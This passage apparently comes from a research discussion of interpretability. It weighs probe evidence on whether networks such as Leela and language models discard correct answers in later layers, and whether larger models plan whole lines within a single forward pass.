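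In the forgotten puzzles, Leela loses a correct answer in its later layers. Xu and colleagues' probes for the final answer also worked better in layers between the middle and the end than in the last layer. This is poor evidence that language models discard correct answers in the same way, because the last layers may just be preparing the next word while the final answer is still many words away.

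Most of the negative results on planning come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Planning tended to increase with model size in tests by Hanna and Ameisen and by Maar and colleagues, so larger and more capable models may well plan whole lines rather than phrases. It will be hard to tell from their output whether they do this within a single forward pass, because the strongest models also write out long reasoning before they answer.
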